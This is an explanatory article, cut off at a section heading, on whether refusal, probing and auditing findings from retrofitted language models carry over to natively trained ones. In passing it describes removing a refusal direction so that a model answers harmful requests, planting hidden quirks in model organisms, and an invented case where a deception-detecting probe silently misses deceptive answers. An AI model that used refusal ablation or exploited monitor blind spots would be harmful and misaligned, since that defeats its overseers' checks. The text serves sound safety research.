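# Do safety and interpretability findings transfer from retrofitted models to natively trained ones?

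## Retrofitted and natively trained models

A retrofitted model is a neural network made by altering the architecture, weights or behaviour of an already trained one. A natively trained model either was trained from random weights in its current architecture or acquired the behaviour of interest during ordinary training. Retrofits cost far less to make, so researchers who study the safety and inner workings of language models often examine a retrofit as a proxy and then draw conclusions about the target, a native model. Whether those conclusions hold depends on the kind of finding and on how much the retrofit retains from the original model.

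A team studying how a newer type of language model represents refusal, the act of declining a harmful request, can build on plenty of work on more conventional models. The newer model might be a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of itself on each word, or a diffusion model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. For conventional models, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activations mediates refusal: removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Later results are more complicated. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews work that found whole families of such directions, and other work that separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from a direction for refusing it. *There Is More to Refusal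 in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for eleven categories of refusal and finds that they point different ways, but that steering along them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

The team cannot afford to train a new model from scratch, but it can afford a converted checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved set of weights), and one already exists for the diffusion case. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model, and trained on a further 580 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5 itself on 18 trillion.

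Suppose the team finds a refusal direction in Dream 7B. It might be how diffusion models represent refusal. It might equally be left over from Qwen2.5, or come from the 1.8 million instruction-and-response pairs on which Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the converted model. Ye and colleagues deliberately kept at least one feature of conventional models, which use the internal state at one position to predict the token at the next. Other diffusion models predict a masked token at its own position, so a finding about where in the text Dream 7B holds its information is a poor guide to diffusion models in general. Comparing Dream with LLaDA would be only a limited check, because the two differ in size, data and recipe as well as in origin. A clean comparison needs a retrofitted model and a native one that are alike in everything except origin, and few such pairs exist.

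### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step lets every position draw on earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was there, so that, leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

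u = x + attention(x), and then x′ = u + feed-forward(u).

The residual stream is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. This is a large part of why retrofitting works, because a new component can replace an old one as long as it adds roughly the right thing to the total. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) rely on this property in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, where they loop a block of layers from a trained model by feeding the block's output back in as its input.

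In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many of these networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and picks the top few. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts where each token uses four, or about 3%. Each token uses a larger share of the whole model, because attention and the other common parts run for every token.

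Models are trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, usually the next token, over trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Most knowledge comes from pretraining, and refusal comes largely from post-training. A retrofit can happen before, between or after these phases.

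### What the tools measure

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, such as whether the request in the prompt is harmful. High accuracy means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

Steering vectors test whether a model uses a given representation. The most common way to compute one is to subtract one average activation from another. For refusal, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) averages the activations at some layer over prompts that the model refused, then subtracts the average over prompts that it did not refuse to get a vector r. Adding a multiple of r to the activations should induce refusal, and removing each activation's component along r should suppress it. The method needs some adjustment from one model to another, even among ordinary dense models. To measure how closely a question's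 activation aligns with r, the paper uses the last token of the prompt for Qwen3-8B but the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B.

Marbut and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, applied the method to three open mixture-of-experts models, and steering worked in these too. Steering a single expert recovered 78% of the full effect on average when the experimenters let the location vary, but only 54% when they kept to the location that suited the whole layer. Refusal seems to be spread unevenly across the experts in these models. The spread might be different in a model whose experts all began as copies of one network.

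The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which ranks possible next tokens as if the remaining layers added nothing. Repeating this at each layer shows where the opening words of a refusal come to rank first. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the refusal work with eleven categories, this method identified a core of features common to all refusals and category-specific features that shape their style.

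Audits and safety evaluations examine a model's behavior more than its internal mechanisms. An evaluation runs a fixed set of prompts or tasks and scores the outputs, for example by the share of harmful requests refused or the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) that succeed. In an audit, investigators look for problems they haven't been told about, such as a hidden objective. They may only be able to talk to the model, or they may also have access to its activations and training data.

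### Four kinds of retrofit

Upcycling builds a mixture-of-experts model out of a dense one. The original recipe, *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022), copies the attention, embedding and normalisation weights unchanged, replaces the feed-forward network in about half of the layers with a set of identical copies, called experts, and starts only the router from random weights. This conversion lowers quality at first. Some later recipes avoid the drop. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a way to split experts and duplicate router weights so that the new model's initial output exactly matches the dense model's. Other recipes deliberately alter the copies so that the experts will become more different from one another. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) randomly re-initialises part of each expert before further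 training. The amount of further training also varies widely, from a tenth of the dense model's original training compute, at the low end of the useful range reported in *Sparse Upcycling*, to several trillion tokens for Marco-MoE.

Adapters are small trained parts added to a mostly frozen model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds a compact correction to some of the weight matrices and leaves the originals unchanged, so it can be removed. A projector converts the output of an image encoder into vectors that a language model can process alongside text. Both leave the source model intact at first, and training can take anywhere from an hour to a substantial run. In the vision case, developers often go on to train the language model itself on images and text, and the adapter is then only part of what has changed. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) calls this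 later addition of images late fusion, as opposed to early fusion, where training includes images from the start.

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher. The student may see only the teacher's text, or it may learn to match the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The student need not inherit any of the teacher's weights. If it starts from random weights, it fits the definition of a retrofit only loosely, because it has taken only behaviour from another trained model. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, point out that a student trained only on fixed text never encounters the situations that its own mistakes create, and they show such students sliding into repetition or unrelated prose over long outputs.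 To address this, they have the student write the text and the teacher score every token.

Architecture conversion replaces part of a trained model, usually attention, and then trains the model briefly to recover performance. Standard (softmax) attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation on long texts, while linear attention compresses the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) copy everything except the attention blocks. They initialize the new blocks from the old attention weights where an equivalent exists, train each one to imitate the output of the block it replaces (100 million tokens), distil the whole model against the original (250 to 700 million tokens) and finish with some training on longer texts. They trained the feed-forward layers gently because they believed that most of the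 source model's knowledge is in those layers and the embeddings. If they are right, a converted model is reasonably suitable for studying the source model's knowledge, but it is doubtful evidence of how a native linear-attention model would have arranged its own.

The four kinds overlap. Attention conversions use distillation, with the unconverted model as teacher, and often keep some of the original attention. For example, Raje and colleagues keep every fourth attention layer in a 36-layer model and replace the other 27. Dream 7B and the looped models of McLeish and colleagues are also architecture conversions, though they differ in many other ways.

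### What conversion costs

Attention conversions have become cheap. Goldstein and colleagues say converting a model with 72 billion parameters costs under $2,000. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier conversions to hybrids (models that mix softmax attention with a recurrent substitute such as linear attention) that took from about 7 billion to 400 billion tokens; the paper's own conversion took 2.3 billion. Other retrofits need far more training.

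| Retrofit | Source model | Further training (tokens) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5, up to 72B | 0.35–0.7 billion | under 0.005% of the source's training tokens |
| Hybrid attention, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3 | 2.3 billion | under 0.01% of the source's pretraining data |
| Diffusion, Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 580 billion | 18 trillion for the source, 2.3 trillion for LLaDA 8B |
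| Upcycling, Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.1 trillion | up to 36 trillion for Qwen3 models |

Converting a model with little compute can weaken it, mostly in long contexts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, varied the number of softmax layers that a converted model keeps. One such layer was enough for near-original scores on commonsense questions, but recall over long texts kept improving with every layer restored. Raje and colleagues compared six earlier conversion methods and found that the best retained 68% of its teacher's retrieval accuracy. Their own method, using 3 billion tokens in total, retained 100% of retrieval and 83 to 93% of mathematical reasoning. A team that checks its proxy only on short benchmarks could easily miss such a gap, which would affect safety evaluations that involve long conversations.

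Retrofitting gives a model a head start over one trained from scratch, and estimates of how long it lasts vary. McLeish and colleagues trained two looped models on about 120 billion tokens each, one starting from layers of Llama-3.2-1B and one from random weights. By extending the loss curves, they estimated that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up, and they thought even that was probably too low. In Komatsuzaki and colleagues' language experiments, a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch caught up with the retrofitted one after using about 120% of the compute that had trained the original dense model. Tao and colleagues cite an experiment from the OLMoE project in which the lead was shorter. The source model had seen 2 trillion tokens, but the from-scratch model caught up with the retrofit after roughly 500 billion and had overtaken it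 by about the 600 billion mark. All of these comparisons use loss or benchmark scores, and a native model that matches a retrofit on those may still differ from it internally.

### Two senses of "native"

"Native" can describe a model's architecture or its behaviour, and one can easily be native without the other. An architecture is native if it was there from the first training step. A behaviour is native if it arose during ordinary training rather than being planted by researchers.

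DeepSeek-V3.2 has a retrofitted architecture and native behaviour. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its developer's technical report, describes how the company fitted a trained model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, with sparse attention, in which each token attends to 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. The company first trained only the new selecting component for 2.1 billion tokens, with everything else frozen, and then trained the whole model for 943.7 billion tokens. Post-training, also with sparse attention, included reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences. The model's refusal behaviour is native in the sense that nobody planted it as a test. A model organism is the opposite case, with retrofitted behaviour and an architecture that may be native. Researchers deliberately train it to show a known behaviour so that they can test auditing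 methods on it.

Nativeness is also a matter of degree. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor, V4-Flash, that trained with dense attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens and then switched to sparse attention. By the strict definition that is a conversion, but most people would call the model native, and for most purposes they would probably be right. Liew and colleagues treat nativeness as a continuum in their work on vision. They vary how many text tokens a model sees before its first image, and early fusion is the case where that number is zero. Even their early-fusion models use a pretrained image encoder.

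Some source models are not native themselves. McLeish and colleagues note that Llama-3.2-1B began as a pruned copy of Llama-3.1-8B and was then trained on 9 trillion tokens using the output probabilities of two larger Llama models. TinyLlama, another of their source models and about the same size, was trained from random weights on 3 trillion tokens. Marco-MoE was upcycled from a model with 0.6 billion parameters but has since been trained on more tokens than TinyLlama. The labels "native" and "retrofitted" are therefore not very informative unless we also know how much training came before and after the alteration.

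### Why researchers use proxies

Sometimes the model that researchers want to study is closed. Probes, steering vectors and the logit lens all need a model's activations, and a company that sells access to its model normally returns only text, so outside teams have to use these methods on a different model.

More often the obstacle is money. Chen and colleagues observe that most academic groups cannot afford to pretrain hybrid models at scale. They concede that converted hybrids usually perform worse than ones trained from scratch, but defend them as a way for such groups to test research ideas. Hybrid-attention models are now a little easier to obtain. Raje and colleagues name several with open weights, including the Qwen3.5 family and Kimi K3. But a researcher who wants the same model with full attention throughout, or with different layers replaced, will usually have to make it.

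The need for variants is a separate reason to study retrofitted models, and it would remain even if every native model were open. To find out which attention layers matter most, Li and colleagues ran a trial conversion for every layer of the model, each time restoring only that layer to softmax attention and training again for up to 700 million tokens. Pretraining a separate model for each layer to answer the same question would be impractical.

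Developers with large budgets face different incentives. Tao and colleagues decided against upcycling because they planned to train for much longer than the upcycled OLMoE model stayed ahead of the natively trained one. They add that upcycling can make sense when a suitable dense model exists and the further training is short. So the mixture-of-experts models that matter most may well be native, while those a small laboratory can make are upcycled and briefly trained. The proxy and the target then differ in both training length and origin, and a simple comparison cannot show which difference caused a result.

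Findings about a retrofitted model do not need to transfer when that model is itself the product. DeepSeek-V3.2 was deployed, and Marco-MoE and Llama-3.2-1B are public releases that people use as they are, so an auditor who finds a flaw in one of them has found it in a model people use. Transfer becomes a question only if someone generalizes the result to sparse attention or mixtures of experts in general.

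## What it means for a finding to transfer

Some findings from a retrofitted model generalise to native models more easily than others, and one short project can produce findings of several kinds. Suppose the team with the converted diffusion model measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, trains a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and shows that removing one direction from the activations stops the refusals. The team then sets a threshold so that the probe can work as an alarm, and finds that it catches more jailbreaks than a rival method. A native diffusion model might share some of these five findings and not others.

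### Five kinds of finding

| Kind of finding | Example on the proxy | It transfers if |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural score | The model refuses a certain share of harmful requests | The target refuses about the same share of the same requests |
| Representation | A probe can read harmfulness from the activations | A probe of the same simple type, trained afresh on the target, reads it about as well |
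| Mechanism | A direction in the middle layers causes refusal | Intervening on the corresponding part of the target has the same effect |
| Fitted tool | This probe, with this threshold, has a known catch rate and a known false-alarm rate | The same weights and threshold give about the same two rates on the target |
| Verdict on a method | Auditing method A beats method B | A also beats B on the target, whatever the two scores are |

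A verdict seems the most likely of these to transfer, because only the order of two scores has to stay the same. Work cited by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* gives this some support. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracies changed but their ranking did not. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and a retrofitted model and a native one rarely share all of theirs. Verdicts on auditing methods may be even more fragile. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same quirks in models. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find with one tool did not always make it easiest to find with another.

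A representation can transfer even when a mechanism does not, because a model may not use everything a probe can read from it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes on one language model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes relied on changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. This is weak evidence, because the probes barely beat that baseline and the 1.5% figure comes from only five problems, which were chosen by a stricter rule.

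Claims about mechanisms also require deciding what makes parts of two models "the same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possible grounds. The parts may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space. Trott considers only the shared function strictly necessary. The timing criterion is hard to apply to retrofits because many of their parts formed in the source model, under a different architecture.

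### The argument from proxy to target

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the use of a benchmark score as an argument, in which a measurement together with some stated assumptions implies a conclusion. Their advice is to write down the intended conclusion, list the conditions it needs, look for evidence on each, and then shrink the conclusion to fit. For a retrofitted proxy and a native target, the argument needs three premises:

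1. The proxy shares with the target whatever produced the finding.
2. The instrument, whether a probe, a set of prompts or a grader, reads the same in both.
3. The effect of retrofitting is small beside the variation among native models.

If all three premises hold, the finding is about as good a guide to the target as a finding from another native model. The premises that matter most depend on the finding. A claim about mechanism depends mostly on the premise of a shared cause, while a fitted tool can fail even if only the premise about the instrument is false.

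It is easy to list ways in which such an argument could go wrong, and harder to say what would make it right. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that research on generalising from one population to another consists mostly of such lists. They propose drawing a diagram of causes and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. An unmarked mechanism is one that the researcher is prepared to assume is the same. In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment x on an outcome y at each age z, and New York's population is older. If only the age distribution differs, the effect in New York is

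P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over ages z,

where do(x) means that the experimenter imposes the treatment and the star denotes New York. The age-specific effects come from Los Angeles and the ages from New York.

When a model's attention is converted to linear attention, its attention blocks must be marked as possibly different from the source model's, but most of the rest started as a copy and changed only a little. If the converted model is compared with a native linear-attention model instead, every part must be marked, because the two sets of weights came from separate training runs. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that when every mechanism is marked, nothing learned in one population helps with the other. Anyone who generalises from the retrofit to native models must therefore be assuming that similar architectures and data lead training to similar mechanisms. That may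 well be true for some mechanisms, but it needs its own evidence.

### Equal behaviour without equal mechanism

Similar behaviour in proxy and target does not establish a shared cause, because networks that behave identically can have very different internals. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove this for a simple kind of network in *Not all solutions are created equal*. The network multiplies its input x by one weight matrix to get a hidden representation, h = W₁x, and multiplies that by a second matrix to get the output, W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same but changes the hidden representation to Qh. To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues choose weights for which the hidden representations of a set of items form the shape of an elephant, while the network still performs its task perfectly.

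The same algebra shows that a network can still represent a property after a change that makes an old probe for it useless. A probe with weights p gives the score pᵀh in the original network. In the altered network it gives pᵀQh, which may be nothing like the original score. A new probe with weights (Q⁻¹)ᵀp recovers the original scores exactly, so the property is as readable as before. A retrofit usually begins with its source model's internal coordinates, so tools from the source have a reasonable chance of working on it. A native model trained from its own random weights has no such link to the retrofit, so experimenters have to measure how much performance a tool loses when they move it from one to the other.

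Braun and colleagues also find conditions that remove most of this freedom. Among networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights, the pattern of similarities between items is always the same, and the representations differ only by a rotation or reflection. Robustness to small random changes in the weights also forces a network to reflect the structure of its task, but robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results. Language models are very different from two-layer linear networks, so the proof shows what can happen but not how often it does. It does show that matching benchmark scores can't establish a shared mechanism.

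Measuring the similarity of the activations directly is an improvement, but it needs a baseline. Usama and Chang found that, on a standard similarity index from 0 to 1, pairs of trained language models averaged 0.612, while pairs of untrained models with random weights averaged 0.864. A high value for a retrofitted and a native model could therefore come from their shared architecture rather than what they learned.

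When the target is closed, even that comparison is impossible. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the resulting problem the extrapolator's circle, in which researchers seem to need the knowledge of the target that they lack in order to show that a model is a suitable stand-in. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's solution, which is to compare the two only at stages where an important difference would be likely to show. The main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically test it on people, so they compared how the three species process it. They found that mice neutralise it very effectively at a second stage of metabolism but rats and humans do not, which made rats the better model of humans.

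With a closed language model, outsiders can usually compare only the final text. That works if every important difference earlier in the computation changes the text, which isn't true of the cancelling matrices of Braun and colleagues. Evidence about the mechanism must then come from elsewhere, such as an open native model that resembles the closed one. Shared ancestry, one of the four grounds for extrapolation compared in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, helps little here because it supports inferences from a retrofit to its source model, which is usually not the target.

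### When the same score means something different

Psychologists have a name for the premise that an instrument reads the same in two groups: measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a simple model of a test item,

score = α + λ × trait + noise,

where α is the item's baseline and λ, the loading, is how strongly the score responds to the trait. Full invariance requires that people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. A weaker version requires only the same loading and lets the baseline and the noise differ.

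An invented example shows how much trouble a change of baseline can cause. A probe gives each of a model's answers a deception score. On the proxy, the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for honest answers and 2 for deceptive ones. The team sets the alarm threshold at 1.64, which catches about 64% of deceptive answers and falsely flags about 5% of honest ones.

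On the target, every score is 0.8 lower. This doesn't change how well the probe ranks answers, so its AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive answer outscores a random honest one, is about 0.92 in both models. But at the old threshold, the probe now catches only about 33% of deceptive answers. False alarms also fall, to about 0.7% of honest answers, so an operator who watched only false alarms might think the probe had improved. If the scores had instead risen by 0.8, the probe would have flagged about 20% of honest answers.

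| Invented case, threshold 1.64 | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | AUROC | False alarms | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | N(0,1) | N(2,1) | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| Target, all scores 0.8 lower | N(−0.8,1) | N(1.2,1) | 0.92 | 0.7% | 33% |
| Target, weaker response to deception | N(0,1) | N(1.2,1) | 0.80 | 5% | 33% |

The team can easily repair the change of baseline by lowering the threshold to 0.84, which restores both original rates. It can find that value using only honest answers from the target, which are much easier to collect than confirmed deceptions. The weaker response in the last row is a change of loading, which no threshold can fix. The catch rate is the same in both cases, so the team can't tell from that rate alone which problem it has. If it reported only AUROC, it would miss the change of baseline.

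Behavioural scores have the same weakness. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average, but hardly anyone would say it had become more intelligent in general. They conclude that invariance between language models cannot be assumed when developers have fine-tuned them to different degrees on different data. Retrofits nearly always get extra training that the native model did not, so a safety score could likewise shift without a general change in safety.

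### How much native models vary

Native models trained by the same recipe differ from each other, so a retrofit only has to be about as informative about a native model as another native model would be. Let σ be the standard deviation of some measurement across native models that differ only in their random seed, and let δ be the average shift that retrofitting adds. If retrofits vary independently and by the same amount, predicting one native model from another has a typical error of √(2σ²), and predicting it from a retrofit has a typical error of √(2σ² + δ²). Using a retrofit therefore makes the error only 6% larger when δ is half of σ, but 73% larger when δ is twice σ.

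Trott (2025) measured this kind of variation in Pythia, a family of small open language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes. Trott looked for attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention step) that attend mainly to the previous token. These heads emerged at nearly the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, but their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A retrofit with its head in layer 4 would therefore not be suspect just because a native model had one in layer 3, but a retrofit with no such head would need explaining. Trott measured only where these heads attend, so the result does not establish that they do the same job in each run.

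The premise about variation becomes easier to satisfy as native models become less alike. If a safety measurement varies widely from seed to seed, a retrofit will probably fall inside the native range, but results from one model will then be a poor predictor of results from another. A small δ/σ is therefore useful only when σ is small enough for the purpose.

### What a matched pair isolates

To estimate δ, researchers need pairs of retrofitted and native models that are otherwise matched, with the same architecture, size and training data. One pair isn't enough, because two models differ by chance even when retrofitting has no effect. With n models of each kind, the standard error of the average difference is σ√(2/n), or about 0.58σ for six of each. The retrofits should also come from separately trained source models. Six conversions of one source would share its peculiarities, which could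 easily be mistaken for effects of retrofitting.

Some comparisons of architectures already control for other differences between models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares three small architectures trained with the same six seeds and on the same text at each step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares models of up to 8 billion parameters with the same data order, seed, tokenizer, depth and width, and does so before post-training so that differences in post-training can't explain the results. Both designs isolate the effect of architecture. A study of retrofitting would also have to hold the architecture fixed and vary only whether the model was retrofitted or natively trained.

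Giving a retrofitted and a native model "the same data" can mean two things, depending on whether the source model's training counts. McLeish and colleagues gave their two looped models equal training, but one started with layers that were already trained, so the comparison measures the benefit of inheriting those layers. Testing whether changing the architecture partway through training has a lasting effect would require training the native model on as many tokens as the source model and the conversion used together. Experimenters could instead stop both models at the same loss, which would equalise ability but not training. Szablewski and colleagues matched their models on behaviour. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed a quirk about equally often, because a stronger quirk might be easier to find regardless of how the model acquired it.

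Released checkpoints, such as Dream 7B and LLaDA, offer almost none of this control. If refusal depends on different layers in two of them, the reason could be their size, data, architecture or post-training rather than their origin. Collecting more checkpoints helps only if these other differences are unrelated to origin, and they probably aren't, since developers with small budgets tend both to retrofit and to train for less time. Agreement between two checkpoints is more informative than disagreement, because a mechanism that appears in both despite their differences is probably fairly general, unless both learned it from the same post-training data.

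### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Safety researchers often want to know whether an intervention that works on the proxy, such as a new kind of refusal training, will work on the target. Medical researchers face a similar question with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for slow ones such as survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two tests. At the individual level, patients who do better on the surrogate should also do better on the final outcome. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the final outcome more.

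A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes well but be a poor guide to a treatment's effect on those outcomes. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, where the surrogate was whether drug treatment before surgery had eliminated the tumour. Patients whose tumours had gone had less than half the hazard of a later relapse or similar event (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet the treatments' effects on the surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on those later events. One possible reason is that patients with a good prognosis do well on both measures whatever the treatment. A treatment can also improve the surrogate while making the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are correlated with cardiac death, but was associated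 with more cardiac deaths in later trials.

By analogy, a retrofitted model and a native model that refused nearly all the same prompts would pass only the individual-level test. This would not show that refusal training improves both by similar amounts. To test that, researchers would have to apply a range of interventions to both models and check whether the effects on one predict the effects on the other. They might also have to repeat the test as methods change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² of one common surrogate was 0.98 across 10 older trials, when patients had few other treatments available afterwards, and 0.46 across 22 trials in a more recent analysis.

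A single failure doesn't show that a proxy is bad. In the simulated cancer-screening trials of *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, 76% found a statistically significant effect on the surrogate, but only 37% found one on mortality. Many trials would therefore show an effect on a valid surrogate and none on deaths. The same could happen to a team that tests an intervention on thousands of prompts with a proxy that is easy to measure, and on only a few hundred with a target that is hard to measure. If the effect seems to vanish, the team should first check whether the smaller test could have detected it.

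## Internal organisation inherited from the source model

A conversion starts from weights that already work, and further training mostly changes them in ways that lower the loss. If the source model's way of doing something still works in the new architecture, nothing pushes the converted model towards the arrangement that training from random weights would have produced. In extreme cases, including some conversions to linear attention, the converted model hardly uses its new component. Even a model that depends on the new component may keep much of its old organisation. Researchers can check this fairly directly in diffusion language models and looped models, because both exist in converted and native versions.

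### Turning an ordinary model into a diffusion model

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they write from left to right. Their training loss on a text is

−Σ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), summed over all positions n,

and a restriction on the attention step keeps each position from drawing on later ones. Diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream learn to fill gaps instead. For each training text, the procedure picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1 at random, replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t, and has the model predict all the missing tokens at once. The loss is

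−(1/t) Σ log p(xₙ | partly masked text), summed over masked positions only.

The factor 1/t compensates for the smaller number of masked tokens when t is low. Attention runs in both directions, so a prediction can use the text on both sides of a gap. To write an answer, the model starts with only masks, predicts every position, keeps some predictions, masks the rest again and repeats.

Converting an autoregressive model into a diffusion model requires few changes. Dream 7B has the same configuration as its source, Qwen2.5-7B. Ye and colleagues let each position attend to later ones and replaced the 1/t weight in the loss with a weight for each token that depends on how much unmasked text is nearby. They kept Qwen2.5's one-position shift. If the third word of "the cat sat down" is masked, LLaDA predicts "sat" from its state at the mask, while Dream predicts it from the state at "cat", as Qwen2.5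 would. Without the shift, training would first have to move that information along by one position, which would disrupt much of what the source model had learned.

### Dream beside Qwen2.5 and LLaDA

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared Dream with both its source and a native diffusion model, LLaDA 8B. They measured how much each layer changes the residual stream. If h is the stream at some token before a layer and h′ is the stream after it, the cosine similarity is

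cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖),

which is 1 if the layer leaves the direction of the stream unchanged. To give a sense of scale, a layer that adds something at right angles to the stream and a third as long produces a similarity of about 0.95.

In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13 and then declines, with the lowest values in the last eight layers. Qwen2.5 has no such plateau, and some of its layers from 2 to 6 already make larger changes. Dream's curve follows Qwen2.5's closely across all layers. Dream also resembles Qwen2.5 when neighbouring tokens are compared within a layer. Neighbouring tokens have very similar states in the first half of LLaDA, while in Dream and Qwen2.5 the state changes substantially from one token to the next at every depth.

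A layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream might still matter, so Goel and colleagues also removed layers and measured how much performance fell. They skipped the layers with the highest similarity, but never two in a row. The table shows their results as a share of each model's score with all its layers, averaged over two mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct | Dream Instruct | Dream Base |
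|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| 4 | 93% | 43% | 29% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 5% | 4% | 17% |

LLaDA performs almost as well without six of its 32 layers, although it needs some of its early layers. It kept 94% of its score on one mathematics benchmark when the experimenters removed eight scattered layers, but only 40% when they removed eight consecutive ones.

Goel and colleagues point out that Dream Base degrades more gracefully than Qwen2.5, and suggest that diffusion training partly restructured Dream. I expect a comparison of two base models would be stronger evidence, but the only Qwen2.5 model in the table is instruction-tuned.

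Its proper counterpart, Dream Instruct, does no better than Qwen2.5 however many layers are removed, and does clearly worse with four removed. The averages also hide some noise. On one coding benchmark, Dream Base kept 48% of its score with two layers removed but 91% with three removed.

These results show that diffusion training did not give Dream the layer profile of LLaDA, but not why. Goel and colleagues favour the explanation that diffusion training produces the plateau and that Dream's inherited weights prevented it. But Dream also shares Qwen2.5's depth, width and normalisation, so perhaps any model with that configuration would have a similar layer profile. The plateau could also be peculiar to LLaDA. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one model of each kind, and they knew of no other diffusion model trained from scratch at a comparable scale. Training a diffusion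 model with Qwen2.5's configuration from random weights would help considerably in separating these explanations. Whichever is right, someone who had studied only Dream would have been wrong about LLaDA's early layers.

### Where Dream has moved away from its source

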